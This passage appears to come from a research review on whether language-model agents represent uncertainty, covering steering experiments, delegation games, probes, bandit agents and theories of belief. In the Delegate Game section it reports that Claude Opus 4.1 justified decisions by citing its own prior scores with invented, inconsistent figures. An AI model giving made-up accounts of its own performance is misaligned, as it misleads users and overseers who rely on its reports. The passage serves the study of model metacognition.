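This is good evidence against a simple cue, but the controls are fairly crude. The ten numbers keep only 23% of the variation in the longer description of each question they were derived from, and the Wikipedia search failed for 320 questions, which all received a score of zero. Both controls might miss a model that reacts to obscure names. Confidence also explained less than half of the variation in abstaining.

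### Steering Gemma 3 27B

For the third phase the researchers needed access to activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google whose weights are public. They scored each question by the margin

*m* = (probability of the top answer) − (probability of abstaining)

and picked 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one, all of which the model had answered correctly. Subtracting the average activations for the small-margin questions from those for the large-margin questions gave them a direction, which they then added or subtracted while the model worked through 500 new questions.

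Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes, so steering did not simply stop the model from working.

Steering might have changed the model's confidence or how readily it abstains at a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues separated the two using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to how readily the model abstains.

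The 67% is less informative than it looks. Gemma chooses the most probable of the five options, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than the top answer. The researchers measured the change in confidence as the change in the gap between these two probabilities. Anything that makes Gemma abstain therefore counts as a loss of confidence, even if it acts only on the option to abstain.

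For example, suppose the model gives its top answer 40%, each of the other three 10%, and abstaining 30%. A push that only doubles the weight on abstaining lowers the top answer to 31% and raises abstaining to 46%, so the model now abstains. Its confidence seems to have dropped by 9 points, but it is no less sure which answer is right, because the top answer still has 57% of the probability that the four answers share.

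The steering direction has the same ambiguity, because the margin used to find it includes the probability of abstaining. The direction probably does carry some information about the answers, since the two groups of questions differed by 35 points in the probability of the top answer and by 15 in the probability of abstaining, and the model had answered all of them. A cleaner test would be to steer Gemma on questions without the option to abstain and see whether this changed how evenly it spread probability across the four answers.

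### What a model does with a stated threshold

In the fourth phase the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still helped to predict when. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the fitted model puts the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at

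*T* = 1.80*C* − 97.6

with both quantities in per cent. A perfectly obedient model would have *T* = *C*. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the threshold was only 46%. At 54% confidence, it would abstain half the time even if told to answer whenever it was more than 0% confident. It combined its confidence with the instruction, but far too cautiously.

Gemma rarely abstained with the same prompt. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one with which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, its confidence helped predict its decisions, but the link between confidence and action evidently depends on how the instruction is worded.

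The fourth phase comes closest to information-seeking, because the prompt described the fifth option as asking an all-knowing model for advice. But choosing that option ended the question without any reply. Abstaining also requires only a judgement that the answer is likely to be wrong, whereas a sensible search depends on whether searching would help.

In Gemma, probes could read confidence reasonably well at the last token before the answer, but hardly at all at the end of the question, before the four answer options appeared. The signal therefore seems to come from comparing the options. An agent deciding whether to run a search usually has no set of options to compare, so it would need to estimate its uncertainty in some other way.

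### A game adapted from animal tests

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a task in which the alternative to answering has a known value. In its Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or hands it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the number the team gets right. The model first sees 50 earlier questions, each marked with whether the teammate got it right. If the teammate was right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%.

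Like the opt-out tests on animals, the game doesn't require the player to describe its confidence. This is useful with language models, whose explanations can be unreliable. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its decision by citing its score on the earlier questions. It gave the score as 11 out of 50 in one reply and 32 out of 50 in another, though nobody had told it either figure.

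Ackerman compared each decision with the model's result on the same question in an earlier test without a teammate. He controlled for visible signs of difficulty, including the question's subject, answer type, length and share of non-letter characters. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

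With these controls, the correlation between getting a question right in the earlier test and choosing to answer it in the game never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Many of the correlations were still statistically reliable, and newer models tended to do better. The decisions correlated more strongly with the entropy of the model's answer probabilities in the earlier test, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model. The true connection may be somewhat stronger, because a choice between two actions can't correlate perfectly with a graded quantity.

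Visible signs of difficulty often predicted the decisions at least as well, and the models sometimes used them wrongly. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Most models delegated more questions to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even to one with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than its stronger member would have alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

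The game also raises the problem of response competition that Hampton identified in animals. When a model can answer the question, it puts most of its probability on that answer, leaving little for the token that means "delegate". When it can't, no answer dominates, and the model can end up delegating for that reason alone. The same could happen when Gemma chooses between four answers and abstaining.

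To test this, Ackerman ran a version in which the model first wrote only whether it would answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The models he tested generally still showed the effect, though it was weaker. In related work, Kumaran and colleagues showed the models their own first-phase answers and asked how likely each was to be correct. These ratings helped predict abstaining even after the researchers took the answer probabilities into account. Competition between answers therefore doesn't seem to explain everything, but it may explain part of both results.

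Training can make a model's reports about what it knows more accurate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. The reward was highest when a model answered correctly and also said that it knew. This training raised *d*′ from 0.29 to 1.02 for one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, where *d*′ measures how well the model's "yes" and "no" reports separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

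Park and colleagues also taught a model some invented facts before training it on ordinary trivia. The model then got better at reporting whether it knew the invented facts too, although it had never practised this on them. A model can't do this by learning which real subjects it is good at. When the researchers transferred the weight changes gradually, a small set of the largest ones accounted for most of the improvement. But the study only tested the model's reports of what it knew, so it doesn't show whether the model would also search more selectively.

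### Removing a feature from a model that plays an alchemy game

The studies of confidence concern a decision to answer or pass, whereas *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* describes an intervention on exploration. It uses the game Little Alchemy 2, in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 attempts, Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25 elements on average and GPT-4o 35, compared with 42 for people and 177 for OpenAI's o1.

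The researchers defined the uncertainty of an element as

*U* = √(log *T* / (*n* + 1))

where *T* is the number of attempts so far and *n* is the number of times the player has used that element. This resembles the bonus in UCB1. At any point in the game *T* is the same for every element, so ranking elements by *U* is the same as ranking them by how rarely the player has used them. That is only a rough guide to what remains unknown. If a player has 100 elements and has combined water with nine of them, water counts as fairly certain, though its combinations with the other 91 are still untested.

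The researchers looked for this quantity inside Llama 3.1 70B using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that redescribes activations as a set of features. The best-matching feature, in layer 2 near the start of the model, correlated with *U* at 0.73. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model made mostly invalid moves, such as naming elements it didn't have. Too few valid moves remained to measure whether it still favoured rarely used elements.

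The researchers conclude that the feature plays a fundamental role in the task. That may be true, but a feature that tracks how often each element appears in the list of past attempts would also correlate with *U*, and the model might need it just to read that list. Removing such a feature could stop the model from playing even if the model doesn't use it to decide what to try next. Even partly weakening or strengthening the feature made the model play worse, which also suggests it has a more general function.

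The researchers repeated the experiment on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which could still make enough valid moves to analyse. Setting the matching feature to zero reduced its preference for rarely used elements. But its performance also fell sharply, and the intact model was already weak, having discovered only nine elements. A model that has trouble reading its history would also stop favouring rarely used elements.

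### Neurons that respond to unclear questions

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for a signal of question ambiguity inside three small models. They paired unclear questions, such as "Who was president in 1989?", with clear versions ("Who was president in 1989 in Russia?"). Their probes told the two kinds apart with 91% to 97% accuracy. Most of this information came from a single neuron in Mistral and Gemma, and from three in Llama. The same neurons carried it in both sets of questions they tested.

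The researchers then changed these neurons while the models read 500 unclear questions from each set that the models had previously answered directly. Another language model judged whether the models now declined to answer or asked for clarification. The researchers also changed the neurons in the opposite direction on unclear questions where the models had declined to answer or asked for clarification.

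| Model | Neurons changed | Stopped answering directly | Stopped answering directly when all neurons were changed | Started answering directly after the opposite push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 50–52% | 63–93% | 53–56% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18–24% | 69–74% | 20–23% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 12–13% | 54–57% | 17–18% |

*The ranges cover the two sets of questions.*

These effects are large for so few neurons and work in both directions, but it is less certain that the neurons detect ambiguity. The clear questions contain extra details, so they are usually longer, and the researchers averaged the activations over every token in the prompt. Some neurons in language models have a very large value at the first token, regardless of the text. If such a neuron has a value of 300 there and zero elsewhere, its average is 30 for a ten-token question and 20 for a fifteen-token one. A probe could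 then separate unclear questions from clear ones by their length.

This would also explain why so few neurons were enough, and why the probes already worked well in the first few layers. Zhang and colleagues found that their probes rarely mistook ordinary trivia questions for unclear ones, but trivia questions are often long. A better control would pair questions of the same length, or replace the clarifying words with words that don't clarify the question.

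The length of the push alone can't explain why the models stopped answering, but the way the researchers chose its direction might. They compared unclear questions that a model had declined to answer with clear questions that it had answered, and added a suffix to each question to reinforce the same kind of response. The direction may therefore partly encode a tendency to decline. The judge accepted refusals as well as clarifying questions, so the results don't show how often the models tried to find out what the user meant.

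### Making a bandit agent less decisive

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) made an early attempt to steer exploration in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*. Their agent, built on Mixtral-8x7B, played a bandit with two buttons. Even when both buttons gave 100 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the agent soon settled on one. Raising the temperature made almost no difference.

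On each turn the researchers sampled 25 replies from the model and calculated the entropy *h* of its choice between the buttons. They then computed a steering direction

*u* = Σ *h* (*z* − *z̄*) / Σ *h*

where *z* is the activation just before the model replies, *z̄* is its average over that game, and the sums run over all turns and games. Turns on which the agent was undecided count most. Adding *u* to the activations made the agent switch buttons more, and its written reasoning mentioned variance and uncertainty more often. A vector with the same numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so the direction mattered. A vector from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines instead.

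Rahn and colleagues conclude that language models explicitly represent uncertainty about their decisions. Their method seems to have found a general direction for indecision, but indecision need not reflect uncertainty about the buttons' rewards. An agent with plenty of evidence that both buttons are equally good will also be undecided, though it has little left to learn.

The direction may also partly encode how far the game has progressed. The agent was most undecided in the first few turns, and the researchers subtracted each game's average, so *u* points towards the activations of early turns. Adding it late in the game could make the agent behave as if it had just started. An increase in entropy shows only that the agent's choices became more even. To test for directed exploration, one would steer an agent that had pressed one button 20 times and the other twice, and see whether it favoured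 the one it had pressed less.

### Few experiments on searching and asking

A few newer experiments address decisions closer to information-seeking. For example, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* describes an experiment that changes which tool a model picks.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of related work that three other papers from 2026 steer whether a model calls a tool at all. Such steering identifies something that controls tool calls, but *Tool Calling* does not connect that control to how much the model knows. To do so, researchers would have to derive the steering direction from differences in the model's knowledge and show that steering changes the model's searches accordingly.

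*U-Space* (2026) starts from uncertainty rather than from an action. It identifies separate directions for four categories of uncertainty, including ambiguity. Adding the ambiguity direction while a model reasons makes it lose confidence in the part of the text that the researchers target. This is closer to a signal that an agent could use to decide what to ask about. The remaining step is to let the model ask a question and see whether it concerns that part of the text.

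*AmbiSteer* (2026) steers models that answer questions about images towards responses that recognise ambiguity, including requests for clarification when it is unclear which object the user means. The experiment compares steering alone, a plain instruction to ask, and both together. This comparison is useful because an instruction can also make a model ask more without making it less certain.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tests how models respond to changes in their written confidence. The models solve problems step by step and state their confidence after each step, but this confidence rarely drops when they make a mistake. The researchers cut the reasoning off at a mistaken step, replaced the stated confidence with 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. The models responded to the inserted doubt, so, as in the grid experiment, what a model reads in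 its own reasoning affects what it does next. Some of an agent's uncertainty may therefore be in the text it writes, where a probe of a single layer could miss it.

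## Does a learned routine rule out represented uncertainty?

Nobody disputes that training taught language-model agents to search, ask and test. A sceptic can build an argument on this:

1. Training on text and on tool use rewards a model for seeking information in certain contexts.
2. Such training is enough to produce the information-seeking that researchers observe.
3. If a simple process is enough to explain what an agent does, nobody should credit the agent with anything more.
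4. So nobody should credit language-model agents with represented uncertainty.

The first premise is true. The other two are less certain, because training can produce very different mechanisms, some of which include a state that tracks the evidence.

### What a history of training explains

Training explains where a behaviour came from, but not what happens in the model between reading the context and running a search. Training could have produced the searching by instilling either a rule triggered by the word "latest" or an internal state that rises and falls with the evidence.

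Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, find a similar mistake in the claim that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict sequences. Prediction is the goal of training, and a model might track what is true as a means to that goal. They compare this with evolution, which selects for reproductive success but has produced people who track the truth, at least on some subjects.

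Animals that look before choosing have also learned or evolved to do so. The chimpanzees that used a pipe to lift lids, for example, had practised before their searches became selective. If a history of reward ruled out represented uncertainty, it would rule it out in apes and people too.

A sceptic can answer that language models, unlike apes peering into tubes, have read countless descriptions of people searching when they were unsure, and could copy the outward pattern without the state behind it. This difference weakens the behaviour as evidence but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent with represented uncertainty would search selectively on ordinary questions 90% of the time, and one that only copies the pattern would do so 80% of the time. Seeing selective searches would then multiply the odds of represented uncertainty by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If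 misleading cues reduced the copying agent's rate to 20% and left the other agent's at 90%, the factor would be 4.5. A test with misleading cues is therefore stronger evidence than many ordinary tests.

### Which explanation is simpler?

The premise about simple explanations comes from animal psychology. In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon, and the deflationary accounts of the tubes task follow it.

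Applying the canon requires ranking mechanisms from lower to higher, and the ranking is often unclear for trained networks. Suppose an agent has seen 20 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and has to predict the next one. An agent with a separate learned response to each possible sequence would need 1,048,576 responses. An agent that counts heads would need only 21, one for each possible number of heads. Counting is the simpler mechanism, and it is also the one that tracks the evidence. Copying the last toss would be simpler still, but it would predict badly, so it can't explain good predictions.

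The canon therefore favours an explanation based on a cue only if the cue accounts for the behaviour. A flattering label explains why a model stayed with the worst arm of a bandit. But a time reference can't explain why GPT-5 mini searched for some questions and not others in Kale's study, because every question had one.

### A network that has to keep count

Some tasks can't be done well without a summary of the evidence. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain this with a network that learns to predict coin tosses. Each training sequence comes from a new coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network predicts each toss, and its penalty is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the actual result. Within a sequence, it carries only a memory state from one toss to the next.

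The penalty doesn't mention uncertainty, and the network never learns a coin's true bias. But of all the training sequences that begin with two heads and a tail, 60% continue with another head, because coins that favour heads are more likely to produce that beginning. The network therefore gets the lowest average penalty by predicting heads with a probability of 60%. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the best prediction is

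(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

A statistician would get the same answer from Bayes' rule, which reweights each possible bias by how well it predicted the tosses so far. The resulting weights are the posterior. The network can learn to make the same predictions without anyone programming the rule into it.

Remembering only the latest prediction would not be enough, as three histories show:

| Tosses so far | Best prediction of heads | Best prediction after one more head |
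|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 66.7% |
| 1 head, 1 tail | 50% | 60% |
| 4 heads, 4 tails | 50% | 54.5% |

The best prediction is 50% in all three cases, but the next head should change it by a different amount in each. The network can only update correctly if its memory reflects how much evidence the 50% is based on. The numbers of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything relevant to predicting future flips.

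Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of ten coin tosses and plotted its memory states. The plot closely resembled a diagram of the possible counts of heads and tails, in which a head followed by a tail leads to the same point as a tail followed by a head.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. They chose tasks for which they could calculate the best possible strategy. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of an agent using that strategy.

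They also compared the networks' internal states with the ideal agent's. They trained a separate network to translate the states of one agent into those of the other, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation from the trained networks to the ideal agent worked very well. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the trained networks kept unnecessary details, such as the order of the tosses.

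On the bandit tasks, an untrained network's states often matched the ideal agent's about as well as a trained network's did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own internal state, from which a translator can recover the counts. The untrained network's states contained this information, but the network did not use it to choose well. For the same reason, a probe could read uncertainty from a language model's activations even if the model does not use it.

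In the trained networks, past results can affect later choices only through the memory state. This state guides action because it varies with the evidence, so the networks represent uncertainty even though training produced all their behaviour. The sceptic's argument therefore does not hold in general, though its conclusion could still be true of language models.

### Exploration without lessons in exploring

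Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, got a similar result with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on records of choices and payouts from many five-armed bandits to predict the best arm in each. This Decision-Pretrained Transformer did no exploring during training. But when it started new games with no history and sampled each choice from its predicted probabilities, its regret was about as low as that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

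The two-armed bandit shows why. Arm A has paid 8 times out of 10 and arm B once out of 2. If all payout rates are equally likely at the start, B is the better arm in about 18% of training games with this record. A model that learns to name the better arm will therefore give B a probability of about 18%. If it samples its choice from that distribution, it tries B about 18% of the time, as Thompson sampling does. Its output probabilities are estimates of which arm is better because it was trained to name the better arm, whereas ordinary language models are not trained on that target.

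Lee and colleagues proved that the match is exact if the model fits its training distribution perfectly. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the result as three implicit steps: form a posterior over the possible tasks, draw one task from it, and take the best action for that task. The theorem shows only that the model's choices have the same distribution as those of an agent that takes these steps. The model could instead produce that distribution by directly calculating each arm's chance of being best.

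### Why language models may not have learned this

These results don't automatically transfer to general language models. The small networks were trained on huge numbers of similar games and rewarded for the right answer. A language model's training text contains few bandit problems, and the first stage of its training rewards predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. Ortega and colleagues also call it a very strong assumption that training finds the best solution, and they warn that a network may fail on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

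Another obstacle is that people often know more than they write down. The theorem assumes that the choices in each training record depend only on the results seen so far. If the choices came from an expert who already knew the best arm, they are evidence of which arm is best, and a model should learn to favour the arm the expert chose most. When Lee and colleagues trained a version of their transformer on records that included expert choices, it behaved much like a pessimistic rule that marks down little-tried arms, which is the opposite of what UCB does.

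A language model's training text contains many choices made by people who knew what they were doing. If a model treats its own earlier choices as if such a person had made them, it would keep repeating them. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain why models in the two-planet game stayed with one planet and why agents in simulated laboratories stayed close to earlier experiments.

Language models might also learn to update on evidence without special training. Ortega and colleagues show that a network with limited memory can, in effect, turn one long stream of data into many short tasks, because each time it returns to the same internal state, it faces a new stretch of data with a different hidden cause. They call this spontaneous meta-learning and note that developers can't easily control what the network learns this way. Lee and colleagues leave open what their findings mean for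 existing language models.

The argument from training therefore applies only to the extent that an agent performs well. An agent that came close to the best possible choices across many uncertain tasks would have to keep a summary of the evidence. The same conclusion does not follow for the older models that abandoned the best arm or followed its label.

### Copying an agent that explores

Developers can also train a language model to imitate an algorithm that explores well, such as UCB. In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next choice from the list of earlier choices and rewards. They scored each model by its win rate, the share of comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more reward. Training raised Flash's win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%, while UCB scored 90.6%.

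The training carried over to harder games. After training on easy games with five arms, the model had a win rate of 48.4% on hard games with 20 arms. The untrained model's win rate was 34.0%, even though it had a summary of the counts and averages.

Even if the trained model only copies UCB, a perfect copy would have to keep track of the amount of evidence for each option as well as its average. If option A has succeeded in 8 of 10 tries and option B in 1 of 2, UCB1 picks B. If B has instead succeeded in 10 of 20, its average is the same, but UCB1 picks A because B's average is now less uncertain.

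The fine-tuned model did not copy UCB perfectly, so it may have learned something cruder. UCB spreads its choices so widely at first that after 100 turns its least-chosen arm still had about 82% of an equal share, so simply rotating through the arms would match many of its early choices. The model must have learned more than constant rotation, which would add regret at a steady rate, because its regret grew more and more slowly. But rotating for a while and then staying with the arm that gave the best rewards would also slow the growth.

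Another result makes it less likely that the model learned UCB's rule. Nie and colleagues trained it on histories with the relevant statistics already worked out, which should have made the rule easier to learn, but its win rate was only 28.3%. Researchers could test the two possibilities with invented histories in which the arm next in rotation has been tried many times and another only a few. A model that tracks the evidence should choose the less-tried arm.

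### A posterior written in words

An agent can also keep its uncertainty in text. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, implement a version of Thompson sampling that uses sentences instead of probability distributions. It makes three calls to a language model. The first updates a written summary of what the agent has learned and how uncertain the rest is. The second uses this summary to generate one plausible hypothesis about the environment. The third chooses actions as if that hypothesis were true.

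In the word game Wordle, for example, the hypothesis is a possible target word. The agent guesses it, gets feedback on each letter and revises its summary. With GPT-4o, this agent did better than earlier designs using the same model, although no prompt told it to explore.

The written posterior is only approximate, and Arumugam and Griffiths do not present it as a true Bayesian posterior. In a five-armed bandit, the updating model kept sensible counts of successes and failures, but the model that proposed hypotheses often just favoured the arm with the most successes. Raising that model's temperature above 1 made the agent explore more like Thompson sampling, so some of its exploration came from the temperature setting rather than the written posterior.

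The agent also depends on how well the model keeps its records. In a small game where each attempt to swim up a river succeeds only 35% of the time, GPT-4o could not reliably maintain the long summary, but with o1-mini the agent's regret was comparable to that of the standard algorithm.

There is good evidence that the text guides what the agent does. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o began by listing possible causes and their probabilities, but the list sometimes left out the true cause. When the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, and let GPT-4o assign its probability, the agent did much better.

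The system as a whole therefore has a state that varies with the evidence and guides action. It is less clear whether the model itself has one, because the summary is outside its weights and activations, and a person could edit it between calls. Arumugam and Griffiths distinguish a language model that implements an algorithm from an algorithm implemented with language models, and their agent is the second kind. Philosophers who think a notebook can be part of someone's memory might still count the summary as part of the agent's mind.

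The model deserves more credit here than in Battleship, because it has to read each result and work out how the summary should change, whereas in Battleship handwritten code updated the weights on possible boards. But it might do this well when asked and still not track its uncertainty otherwise. An ordinary agent that writes down tallies as it reasons is an intermediate case, since nobody gives it a procedure to follow. Its tallies count as represented uncertainty only if changing them would change its choices in the right way.

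### Three theories of belief

In philosophy, a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, such as 70% confidence that the prize is in the left-hand box. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

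They also doubt the usual ways of measuring a model's credences. One is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers, but a user can change the counts by changing the temperature, without changing the weights. A temperature of 1 may be the natural choice, because developers typically use it in training, but that doesn't explain why the counts should match the model's confidence. Another is to use token probabilities, but if a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine these into one credence.

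Part of the difficulty is that theories of belief disagree about what researchers should be measuring.

**Representational theories** require an internal state that stands for the proposition and plays the right part in reasoning and action. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for such a state in a language model, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it should be mostly right on subjects the model ought to know about.
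- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and probability, so that the credences for "left" and "not left" add up to 100%, and it should not depend on the wording.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it should work across subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in deciding what to output.

A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested another team's truth probes on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Keeling and Street add that a state that predicts whether a sentence is true need not be a belief, since a desire could happen to correlate with the truth.

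The best objection to representational theories is that they may require an unnecessary separate state. A network could weigh the evidence correctly through many overlapping calculations, none of which represents a 70% chance of "left". Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require such a state. They look for one in language models because researchers can inspect a model's internals much more easily than a person's.

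**Dispositional theories** identify a credence with a tendency to act in certain ways. For example, an agent that will give up at most 3 points to find out which box holds a 10-point prize is acting as if it were 70% sure of its first choice. If the prize doubles, it should be willing to give up as many as 6. On these theories, an agent whose choices followed this pattern across many prizes and deductions would have the credence, whatever its internal workings. The agents that kept querying a broken search tool, even when each search lost them points, did not show this pattern.

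Economists often infer credences from choices in a similar way, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money and may not want it. A model that ignores a deduction of points may therefore have a credence but not care about the points.

A deeper objection is that a huge table of prices and responses would produce the right choices too, and few people would say the table was unsure of anything. Keeling and Street make the related point that researchers attribute credences to models to explain their behaviour, but a quantity that merely summarises an agent's choices can't cause those choices.

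**Interpretive theories** hold that an agent has whatever beliefs make the best overall sense of its behaviour. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis both argued that an interpreter must start with charity. Davidson took this to mean assuming that the subject is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, while Lewis took it to mean expecting the subject to make the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. Long stretches of sensible searching and asking would support interpreting the agent as often unsure.

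The best objection is that a system trained on human writing is too easy to interpret charitably. The models in Akke and colleagues' laboratory study wrote about exploring, and an interpreter who trusted what they wrote would have credited them with an interest in uncertain options that their experiments did not show. A careful interpreter would consider the experiments too, but two interpretations may still fit equally well. When Gemini refused to recommend a tank top for cold weather, it may have been nearly certain that the tank top would fail, or it may have followed a routine for matching clothes to the weather. If no further behaviour could separate these interpretations, an interpretive theory implies that there is no fact about which is correct. A representational theory allows that there is such a fact and that the model's activations might reveal it.
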